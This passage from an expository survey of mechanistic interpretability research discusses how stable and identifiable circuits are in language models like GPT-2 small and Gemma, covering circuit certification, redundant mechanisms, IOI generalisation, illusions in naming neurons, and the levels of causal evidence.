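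In Gemma 2 2B, circuits found with two different samples of prompts had an edge overlap of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The steering directions were nearly the same (cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97), and so were their effects on the model's behaviour. This is unsurprising, because different edges can connect the same features, and different sets of features can have nearly the same average.

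Changing the ordinary text that Saadatinia and colleagues contrasted with toxic prompts changed the edges more. In one case the overlap in edges fell to 0.07, yet steering still reduced toxicity by 0.118, compared with 0.167 before. For sycophancy, replacing the contrasting prompts with unrelated text made the method fail completely, because the sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the new text was not. In the toxicity case, naming the steering direction would be safer than naming the edges. The edges only record which features occur together, and the researchers did not test whether one linked feature causes the other.

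### Certifying the result of a search

If unstable edges are the problem, a researcher could keep only the stable ones. Anani and colleagues do this in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Their method works with any search. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it went as follows:

- Start with 100 prompts and delete each one with probability 0.95, which leaves about five.
- Run the search on the remaining prompts and record which edges it selects.
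- Repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions.
- Certify an edge as part of the circuit if there is strong statistical evidence that the search selects it more than 90% of the time. Certify it as outside the circuit if the search leaves it out that often.
- Abstain on every other edge, and leave those out of the circuit too.

The guarantee comes from the random deletions. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces nine prompts. In some runs, the deletions remove every prompt that differs between the old and new datasets, so the search receives the same prompts as before and selects the same edges. This happens with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, so the change can alter the search's selections in at most 37% of runs. An edge that was selected in more than 90% of runs must therefore still be selected in more than 53%. With ten changed prompts, that figure could fall below 50%.

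If p is the probability of deletion and τ is the required frequency, the number of changes the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, r is 9. Increasing p to 0.99 raises r to 50, the figure for the later-year task. But each run then uses only one of the 100 prompts on average, so the guarantee covers circuits that the search finds from almost no data.

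Anani and colleagues prove only that a certified edge keeps its majority for any dataset within the limit. This is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays the same. The share of runs that select an edge could fall from 92% to 60% after a few prompts change. The edge would keep its majority, but the method would now abstain and leave it out. An edge on which the method had abstained could also rise above 90% and enter the circuit.

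The guarantee also covers only a limited number of changes to the data, not an entirely new dataset, and it assumes that the search settings stay the same. It does not show that the search is right, since a search that returned the same edges for every dataset would also pass. For example, a search based on zero ablation would probably keep selecting the strongest of the "capital neurons", even though that neuron carries little information about the city.

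Certification made the circuits smaller. The certified IOI circuit needed 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges to answer every test prompt correctly, while the circuit from ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. Many neurons that the method left out of an image network's circuit for digital watches responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in the same pictures.

The reported gains in accuracy on images are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit for digital watches would have scored 100% if it classified every picture as a digital watch. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A bias in each circuit towards its own class could explain much of that difference.

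### Certifying a fixed circuit

Anani and colleagues compare their guarantee with a different one from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), who check whether a circuit that the search has already found stays faithful when the input changes slightly. For an image, this could mean changing every pixel by up to a small amount. There are far too many such changes to test one by one, so Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification, a set of mathematical methods that can prove a property for all of them at once.

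This rules out a circuit that is faithful on a test image but fails on a nearly identical one. It does not show whether the search would find the same circuit from other images, or whether the circuit is faithful on very different inputs. The exact methods have also limited the work to small models and simple datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. For a language model, natural changes to the input are often large. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" changes the whole vector for that word, so a guarantee about tiny numerical changes might not cover it.

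### Consistent parts and specific parts

Both guarantees apply to a task's circuit as a whole, which may hide differences between individual prompts. Li and Subramani therefore found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, taking the top 10% of units by estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits, then measured what proportion of a typical example's circuit it covered. They call this consistency.

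The table shows consistency alongside specificity, both for EAP-IG. Specificity was measured by ablating each task's own circuit and the circuits for other tasks.

| Units | Typical share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers | Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

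Neither circuits of sparse autoencoder features nor circuits of neurons were both consistent and specific. In Gemma 2 2B, the feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The 3.9% still amounts to about 900 neurons or more, because the models had at least 229,376 neurons and each example's circuit contained at least 22,900 of them. Ablating the recurring neurons caused serious and specific damage to performance on most of the tasks. A name could refer to this smaller group, though it would leave out most of the neurons the search selected for any one example. IOI was an exception, since ablating its recurring neurons did not change the models' accuracy at all.

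In Li and Subramani's experiments, the choice of search method affected which components were found more than the choice of task did. When they used two search methods on the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP layers overlapped by only 0.23. When they used EAP-IG on two different tasks, the overlap was 0.56. Much of that higher overlap is probably due to EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP layers, which made up over 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma models.

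In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, which included addition, IOI and school science questions. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

If a model needs a component for all six tasks, then IOI depends on it, but so do addition and science. Calling it part of "the IOI circuit" suggests that it does something for IOI in particular. The ablation supports the causal link between the component and the behaviour, but the description implied by the name may be wrong, and something like "general processing in the early layers" may fit better. Researchers can't discover this by studying one task, because removing a component that every task needs can damage IOI as much as removing one that only IOI needs.

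A name can still be accurate when circuits for different tasks share parts, because networks may reuse one operation for many purposes and the name can describe that operation. "Induction head" refers to continuing a repeated pattern in any task, so finding the same head at work in another task doesn't count against the name. Li and Subramani cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit also took part in a task about the colours of objects. The earlier researchers took this as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. Overlap alone can't establish that, because both tasks might need the same general processing. To show that the algorithm is shared, researchers would have to show that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks, for example by testing whether they copy a colour word in one and a name in the other.

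It may also help to name only the components that set a task apart. When Li and Subramani ablated the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's, they usually damaged the other tasks at least as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, where ablating these components eliminated 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% of their accuracy on the other tasks. "The addition components" would therefore be a much better name for this smaller set than for the whole circuit.

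## If several circuits do the same job, what does the name refer to?

Repeated searches for a task's circuit often return lists of edges that only partly overlap. Some of the variation is noise in the search. But a network may also contain several circuits that can each do the task. Even a perfect search for one small circuit would then return only one of them.

### Two parts that do the same job

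Suppose a network receives an input x, which is 0 or 1, and should output x. Two of its parts, A and B, each copy x, and the output is A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Networks can easily compute this with a formula that Conmy and colleagues give, 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), where ReLU is a common operation that turns negative numbers into zero.

If a researcher tests for sufficiency with zero ablation, {A} passes, because with B at 0 the output is A, which equals x. {B} passes for the same reason, and so does {A, B}. These results give no reason to prefer any of the three.

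The researcher can learn more by changing parts of the full network. If she sets A to 0 while x = 1, the output stays at 1 because B is still 1. If A alone were the mechanism, the output would have changed to 0. The table shows what each hypothesis implies.

| Test | Actual output | If {A} is the mechanism | If {B} is the mechanism | If {A, B} is the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, no change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
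| x = 1, no change | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| x = 1, both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the same kind of example to compare two types of patching. Noising misses both parts because corrupting either one alone has no effect. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and finds both, since restoring either one brings the output back. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with an OR gate, and none of the three search methods they tested, including ACDC, found both of the gate's inputs.

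Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that this follows from searching for the smallest faithful circuit. They describe circuits using OR gates, AND gates (which need all their inputs) and ADDER gates (which sum them). The smallest faithful circuit includes every input to an AND or ADDER gate but only one input to each OR gate, and it doesn't matter which. A search that rewards small size will therefore leave out A or B, although both are working. They address this by running noising and denoising searches and comparing the results. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function.

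### The identified class

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. When more than one circuit passes the tests, we can still describe the set of circuits that pass, which we call the identified class.

Let T be a set of tests. Each test combines an input x with an intervention i, which may be to change nothing. For each test, the hypothesis that circuit C is the mechanism implies some output, and e(C, x, i) is the difference between that output and the full network's. For a tolerance ε, the identified class is

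I(T) = {C : e(C, x, i) ≤ ε for every (x, i) in T}

In the example, with ε = 0 and no interventions, the class contains {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Setting A to 0 removes {A} from the class, and setting B to 0 removes {B}.

Adding tests can never enlarge this class as long as the candidates, the error measure and ε stay the same. Any circuit that passes the larger set of tests also passes the original ones.

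Many faithfulness scores use average error, which can let a circuit that failed a hard test pass once easy tests are added. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a circuit has an error of 0.2 on the first test and 0 on the second. Its average error is 0.2 after the first test, so it fails, but the average drops to 0.1 after the second, so it passes. Under the worst-case rule, it would still fail.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a worst-case rule to replacement values as well as inputs. Several circuits can still pass this strict rule. In one of their examples, a network combines six parts using XOR, which gives 1 when two values differ. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. The repeated parts cancel, so the output is always x₂. The first part alone always gives the right answer, and so do the second and fourth together, though neither of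 those two does so alone.

Choosing the smallest circuit would select the first part in this case, but the rule fails in the A OR B network, where {A} and {B} are tied for smallest and both are wrong.

### Every circuit in a very small network

Méloux and colleagues measured how large the class can be by using networks small enough to test every candidate. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes XOR perfectly. They ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and found that 85 of them always gave the right answer.

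They then looked for interpretations of each circuit by starting from the inputs and listing every logic gate that fitted each neuron's activations. One neuron can fit several gates. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7. The possible combinations multiply from neuron to neuron, and the circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

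Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "x or y, but not both" or "x without y, or y without x". They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

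As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

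These counts exaggerate the number of rival mechanisms. They include a circuit twice if it also works with a useless connection added. The neuron in the example above tracks how many inputs are 1, and "AND" and "OR" are both rough descriptions of that. {A} also shows that a circuit that computes XOR in isolation isn't necessarily the whole mechanism when the rest of the network is running.

The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed intervention tests on the full network. Méloux and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy is a weaker standard than full causal abstraction, which requires researchers to account for every part of the network or justify leaving it out. Fewer mappings would probably meet that requirement, though they did not test how many.

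### How many of the 12 neurons matter

The second study examined 12 "halfway neurons", which can change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba" when patched. Patching all 12 made the halfway answer's logit higher than the correct answer's for 28 of the 32 questions. Nobody can test every circuit in a language model, but 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz patched each one to see which could also flip the answer.

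In the table, an effect of 1 means that patching reduced the margin in favour of the correct answer to zero.

| Model | Neurons in the smallest flipping subset | Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | Typical effect on the group's own question | Typical effect on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 | 1.89 | 0.09 |
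| Gemma-3-1B | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

The full group was never necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For eight of the 28 questions, a single neuron was enough.

When two separate subsets each flip the answer, a simpler explanation than A and B is that the neurons' effects roughly add up. A subset's effect was usually a little smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 1.8, any four neurons will flip the answer, so the group contains three separate flipping subsets. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. The number of separate flipping subsets therefore changes with the model's confidence, even though the neurons are the same.

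Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this difference is only suggestive. In the terms used by Chen, Yang and colleagues, these groups look more like ADDER gates than OR gates. A subset that can push the model away from "Scar" also may not be able to produce "Scar" by itself, so these results do not show that the model has several complete circuits for the task.

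The weak transfer to other questions is a bigger problem for the name. A group had nearly the same pattern of effects when Yavuz rephrased its question, but had little effect on questions about other subjects. "The halfway neurons" therefore refers at best to a different group for each question.

Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 Lion King neurons, because Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware. It is still unknown whether fewer than 18 neurons, or a different 18, would also have changed that answer.

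### Different edges, same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the circuits do. In their main task, copying, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should output the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC on three samples for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

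Two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands. The difference in the Jaccard index was small (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable in every model. Someone who compared only the lists of edges might have reported a "rare-word copying circuit".

To test that idea, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. Specialised edges should have helped mainly with words of the matching frequency, but the added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

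The edges found in all five conditions were not enough by themselves, recovering only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. The edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In the set found in all five conditions, previous token heads and induction heads, the two types usually responsible for copying, were more common than chance would predict, at least in the larger models.

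The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. Models with more than 70 million parameters produced the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But the researchers replaced the whole residual stream at the last position, in the layer where the swap worked best. That layer was usually near the end of the network, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that models store the answer in a similar form for rare and common words, but not that they reach it by the same steps.

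A method that never finds specialisation would have given the same results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. The same procedure found clear differences between the two rules' circuits in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

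The results also depend on which edges researchers keep when they run a circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges. A node-level test keeps every outgoing edge from any component with at least one selected edge, so if the search chose one of a head's 100 outgoing edges, the test keeps all 100. Switching from the edge-level to the node-level test raised the accuracy of the strict core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A node-level test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect and hide the fact that different sets of edges perform the task.

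A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer and for the shared core. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits might differ: the search is noisy, several small circuits pass the same tests, or the model really has several independent pathways. Their evidence directly supports the first two and is compatible with the third, but to establish the third they would need to ablate chosen combinations of circuits together.

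### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

A shared core may appear partly because researchers run similar searches. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that differ from one another. Their method learns which edges to keep, and after it found one circuit, they penalized it for reusing that circuit's edges.

Researchers found two circuits for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in every test sentence. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Across 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

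Those 11 edges alone still got over 90% of sentences right, and Chen, Jin and colleagues reduced them to three that got 86.7% right. The three edges form a chain from the input, through the first MLP, to the value input of head 10.7 and then to the output. When the researchers banned these edges, they could not find a good circuit for the whole task, but they found good circuits for each of the two name orders separately. They concluded that even these three edges are not indispensable.

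The three-edge circuit also shows why it matters how we define "does the same job". Head 10.7 is one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of names they attend to. With its query and key inputs set to zero, it should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's logit about twice as much, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by penalising repeated names, using a head that normally works against the correct answer. It would belong to the identified class if the only test were choosing the right name with everything else set to zero, but it would not be a small version of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues described.

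A search that can select any of 32,000 edges may assemble other circuits that the intact network doesn't rely on. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help show how often this happens.

Stricter requirements seem to make circuits more alike. Chen, Jin and colleagues used another search method to find IOI circuits. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.064 when they only had to give the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Bayat Makou and colleagues' search also compared all the probabilities, which may partly explain why they found such a useful core. But their circuits would fail if zero ablation were added to the tests, because it reduced accuracy almost to chance in the larger models.

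### What the name could refer to

The identified class contains the circuits that the evidence has not ruled out. It may contain several circuits because the network has several mechanisms, or only because researchers have not run enough tests. In the A OR B network, sufficiency tests leave three candidates, but further tests support just one.

The table gives five possible verdicts on "the x-copying circuit" when {A}, {B} and {A, B} have all passed. The last column shows what must remain stable for researchers to keep each verdict as they add tests.

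| Verdict | Referent in the example | What must remain stable |
|---|---|---|
| The name fails | Nothing | At least two circuits keep passing |
| The name refers partially | Each of the three circuits | The remaining circuits agree on what people use the name to say |
| The name refers to the shared core | Nothing, since no part is in all three | The core stays the same and passes by itself |
| The name refers to the whole redundant system | {A, B} | Each part keeps making a difference in some test |
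| The name refers to a function | Copying x | The remaining circuits all carry out the same steps |

The first verdict follows from Lewis's original rule that a term names nothing if several things fit its definition equally well. The rule seems too strict for circuits, because researchers can often swap one unimportant edge for another, so almost every circuit name would name nothing. The verdict is also premature if another test could leave a single candidate. It is more reasonable when no circuit fits the definition at all.

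Partial reference works better for lists that differ only in peripheral components. By Field's rule, statements that hold for every circuit in the class are still true. Under the worst-case rule, further tests can only remove circuits from the class, so these statements stay true as long as at least one circuit still passes. Under an average-error rule, a new test can admit a circuit for which such a statement is false.

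A shared core is a good thing for the name to refer to if it can do the job alone. The copying cores found by Bayat Makou and colleagues come close, although they consist of edges found in most conditions, not all. The A OR B network has a working mechanism but no core. Even a stable core may not deserve a task's name if it consists of parts that every task needs, like many of the parts Li and Subramani found.

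When the redundancy is real, the name most naturally refers to the whole system. {A, B} is the only candidate in the example that gives the right result in every test, and the same reasoning supports counting backup heads as part of the IOI circuit. But researchers need a way to exclude useless parts. Adding one to a sufficient circuit usually leaves it sufficient, so combining every sufficient circuit could produce the entire network. Even when Chen, Jin and colleagues kept each circuit small, their 20 IOI circuits together contained 7,382 edges, about 23% of the total. To count all of these edges as one mechanism, researchers would have to show that each one matters when certain others are missing.

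Some parallel pathways do different jobs instead of duplicating each other. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run at the same time. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and favours sports in general, while another responds to the name and favours basketball. A name for the whole system should therefore describe how these pathways combine.

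The last verdict treats a circuit name as a word like "heart", which refers to organs with a certain function even when their structure differs. This suits the copying circuits, since their edges vary but each one works on the others' inputs. But the function has to include the intermediate steps. If "the IOI circuit" means anything that chooses the right name, it includes the three-edge circuit, and we learn very little from the name about how GPT-2 small works. To show that several circuits carry out the same function, researchers would have to change an intermediate quantity, such as the position of the repeated name, and get matching results in each circuit.

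One circuit can also contain several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a single circuit covering two tasks' mechanisms can be about as faithful as separate circuits for each task, and that circuits for variants of one task sometimes work poorly on the other variants. In such cases, the model probably uses more than one mechanism for one named task, and researchers should name each mechanism separately.

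### When a unique referent is unnecessary

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If two circuits are equally useful, it may not matter which one a name refers to.

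This is a good reply when the circuits give the same predictions for everything the researcher plans to do. {A} and {B} both predict the normal output correctly, so either is enough for predicting it. But someone who wants to stop the network from copying x and believes that A is the whole mechanism will set A to 0 and find that the output is still 1. For practical use, the circuits in the class can differ, and the class can keep shrinking, as long as the remaining circuits give the same predictions for the interventions people intend to make.

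## How far beyond the tested conditions does the evidence reach?

Two circuits can give the same predictions on every prompt a researcher has tried and still differ on the next one. A claim about a circuit therefore needs a stated range, as Rivat requires for terms in physics. We can call this the claim's evidential range. It has at least five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the experiments on the name movers covered | A claim that needs further evidence |
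|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Short sentences with two names | The heads attend to the right name in a news report |
| Interventions | Path patching and ablation | Tripling a head's output makes the model more confident |
| Output measure | The difference between two names' logits | The heads make the model choose a name over a word like "the" |
| Level of detail | Whole heads | Every part of a head's output helps to copy names |
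| State of the weights | GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it | The heads still copy names after fine-tuning on medical notes |

Any of the claims in the last column could be true, and some probably are.

### The IOI circuit when both names repeat

Wang and colleagues' algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) discards the name that occurs twice, so it shouldn't work when both names repeat. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the full network and the 26-head circuit on variants of such sentences, using 200 sentences of each type. One variant adds "Mary was happy" before John gives away the drink, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench".

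| Sentences | Full network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full network does worse on the new sentences, as expected if it partly relies on discarding repeated names. The circuit still does well on them, so someone who checked only whether it chose the right name would conclude that it works on all three types.

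Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it. In the original sentences, the only important path into the duplicate token and induction heads started at the second "John". The circuit therefore keeps that path, and the test replaces the others with average values. On the new sentences, the circuit receives the signal that "John" has repeated but not the signal that "Mary" has, so it always steers away from "John". S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the full network, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

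Nainani and colleagues then used path patching to look for the circuit that the network actually uses on these sentences, and they found the same heads as before. They added ten edges for the second "Mary" and ten more for the third, and the resulting circuits recovered 75% to 80% of the network's logit difference.

Whether the original circuit generalises depends on the level of detail. All 26 heads carry over, but the list of edges has to grow from 110 to 120 or 130. The algorithm "discard the repeated name" is incomplete, because it doesn't specify which name to discard when two are repeated. Nainani and colleagues found part of the answer in head 2.2, which mostly attends to whichever name came first, and left the rest to later work. The overlap in edges is weaker evidence than the overlap in heads, because the researchers built the new circuits by adding edges to the old one.

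### Failures on ordinary sentences

A circuit can also fail on sentences of the original kind. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the worst cases of three published circuits. For each, they combined 1,000 normal inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones to make a million pairs, and gave everything outside the circuit its values from the corrupted input. They then compared the network's probability M(t) for every token t with the circuit's probability C(t), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

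D = Σ M(t) · ln(M(t) / C(t))

D is 0 when the network and the circuit give identical probabilities. If the network were certain of one token and the circuit gave that token a probability of 0.7%, D would be about 5.

| Circuit | Average D | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit can have a very poor average even though it originally recovered 87% of the logit difference, because the two measures test different things. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.01 and "the" 0.39, and the circuit gives them 0.060, 0.001 and 0.939. In both, "Mary" is 60 times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is the same, yet D is about 1.1. The corrupted sentences could also mention a different place and object, which Wang and colleagues never expected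 their circuit to track.

Comparisons between inputs are more informative because the measure and the procedure stay the same. Many of the worst IOI cases involved a kiss or a necklace. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the network that the circuit leaves out. Because D covers every token, the failure could also concern words other than the two names. Measuring the logit difference on the same sentences would help settle this. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted input with a parameter called "file", and the circuit wrongly predicted "file". The later-year circuit held up better, and its most likely token matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

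The paper also calculates how many samples researchers need to make claims about bad cases. With 1,282 independent pairs, for example, there is a 95% chance that the 96th percentile in the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This holds for a distribution of any shape, but only for the population that the researchers sampled. Their IOI sentences used eight objects, so a larger sample of those sentences would not provide evidence about other objects.

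### One neuron with three apparent meanings

The names of single units have the same problem. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer outputs at a special token representing the whole sentence. They called these numbers neurons, though they are not hidden units of an MLP. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meanings of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events on particular dates, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only the Quora questions might have called it "the song neuron".

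Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had selected each group. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the groups of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the groups of sentences that scored highest along a random direction. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

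Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by geometry. BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster and have something in common. The four datasets occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences in each come from a different cluster. A clear pattern in one dataset's furthest sentences is therefore weak evidence that the direction has that meaning in other data, or that the network uses the direction at all.

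Later work has found ways to reduce this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies MLP neurons that promote one particular next token, using prompts from at least two parts of a varied dataset. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Naming a neuron for its output, as Shone and Dunlap did with the "John" neuron, also helps, because the output vector doesn't change with the dataset. Researchers still need varied text to learn when the neuron produces that output and what effect it has.

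### The dispute over Goodfire's test data

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents are behind Goodfire's recent claims about neurons. The post argues that people want interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is not enough. It suggests testing on gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, "glitch" tokens that cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than just reading the prompt.

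The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on such text. But Goodfire's averages can't rule out that they do. Removing the weakest neuron activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. With a starting loss of 2, that would be an average rise of 0.058 per token. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about 1/330 of the probability it gave before. No one has shown that the damage is this concentrated, but the average would be the same if it were.

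Rare text can also reveal another role for a neuron. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a small sample could easily miss. Their test uses new passages that the model wrote from the descriptions, so it is unlikely to find inputs the descriptions missed.

Neuron descriptions work best for strong activations, and a result can also depend on the strength of an intervention. *Neuron Persona Library* took the output vector of each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons, added it to the residual stream or subtracted it, and asked the model "Who are you?" At full strength, the added vector was 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Intervening on one neuron in layer 7 made it say it was a smallpox virus. "The smallpox neuron" would be a poor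 name on this evidence, because a single neuron probably contributes far less in normal use and may then have a different effect. *Neuron Persona Library* also warns that its results come from only one prompt.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Researchers can also overstate what kind of evidence they have. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The table shows their example of a model refusing harmful requests at each level.

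| Level | Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict refusal | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, and it will handle new jailbreaks |
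| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same change works on other prompts |

An association between activations and refusals doesn't establish that the model uses those activations to refuse, because an earlier layer might detect a harmful request and affect both by separate routes. Intervening on the activations can rule that out, but an average effect doesn't show how individual prompts were affected. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests before a change and 60 afterwards. The change may have added 40 refusals and kept the original 20, or it may have made the model refuse 60 requests it previously accepted and accept all 20 it previously refused.

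Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a claim about one specified change to the activations, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same weights with and without the change. Counterfactuals about concepts are much harder to verify. To test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, for example, the researcher has to know which change in activations amounts to recognising harm.

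Evidence at a higher level doesn't necessarily cover a wider range of conditions, since the counterfactual result in the table covers a single prompt. At every level, the evidence depends on what researchers can vary. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, if every change of sentiment in a dataset comes with a change of topic, researchers can't tell from the data whether a direction stands for sentiment or topic.

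### When the weights change

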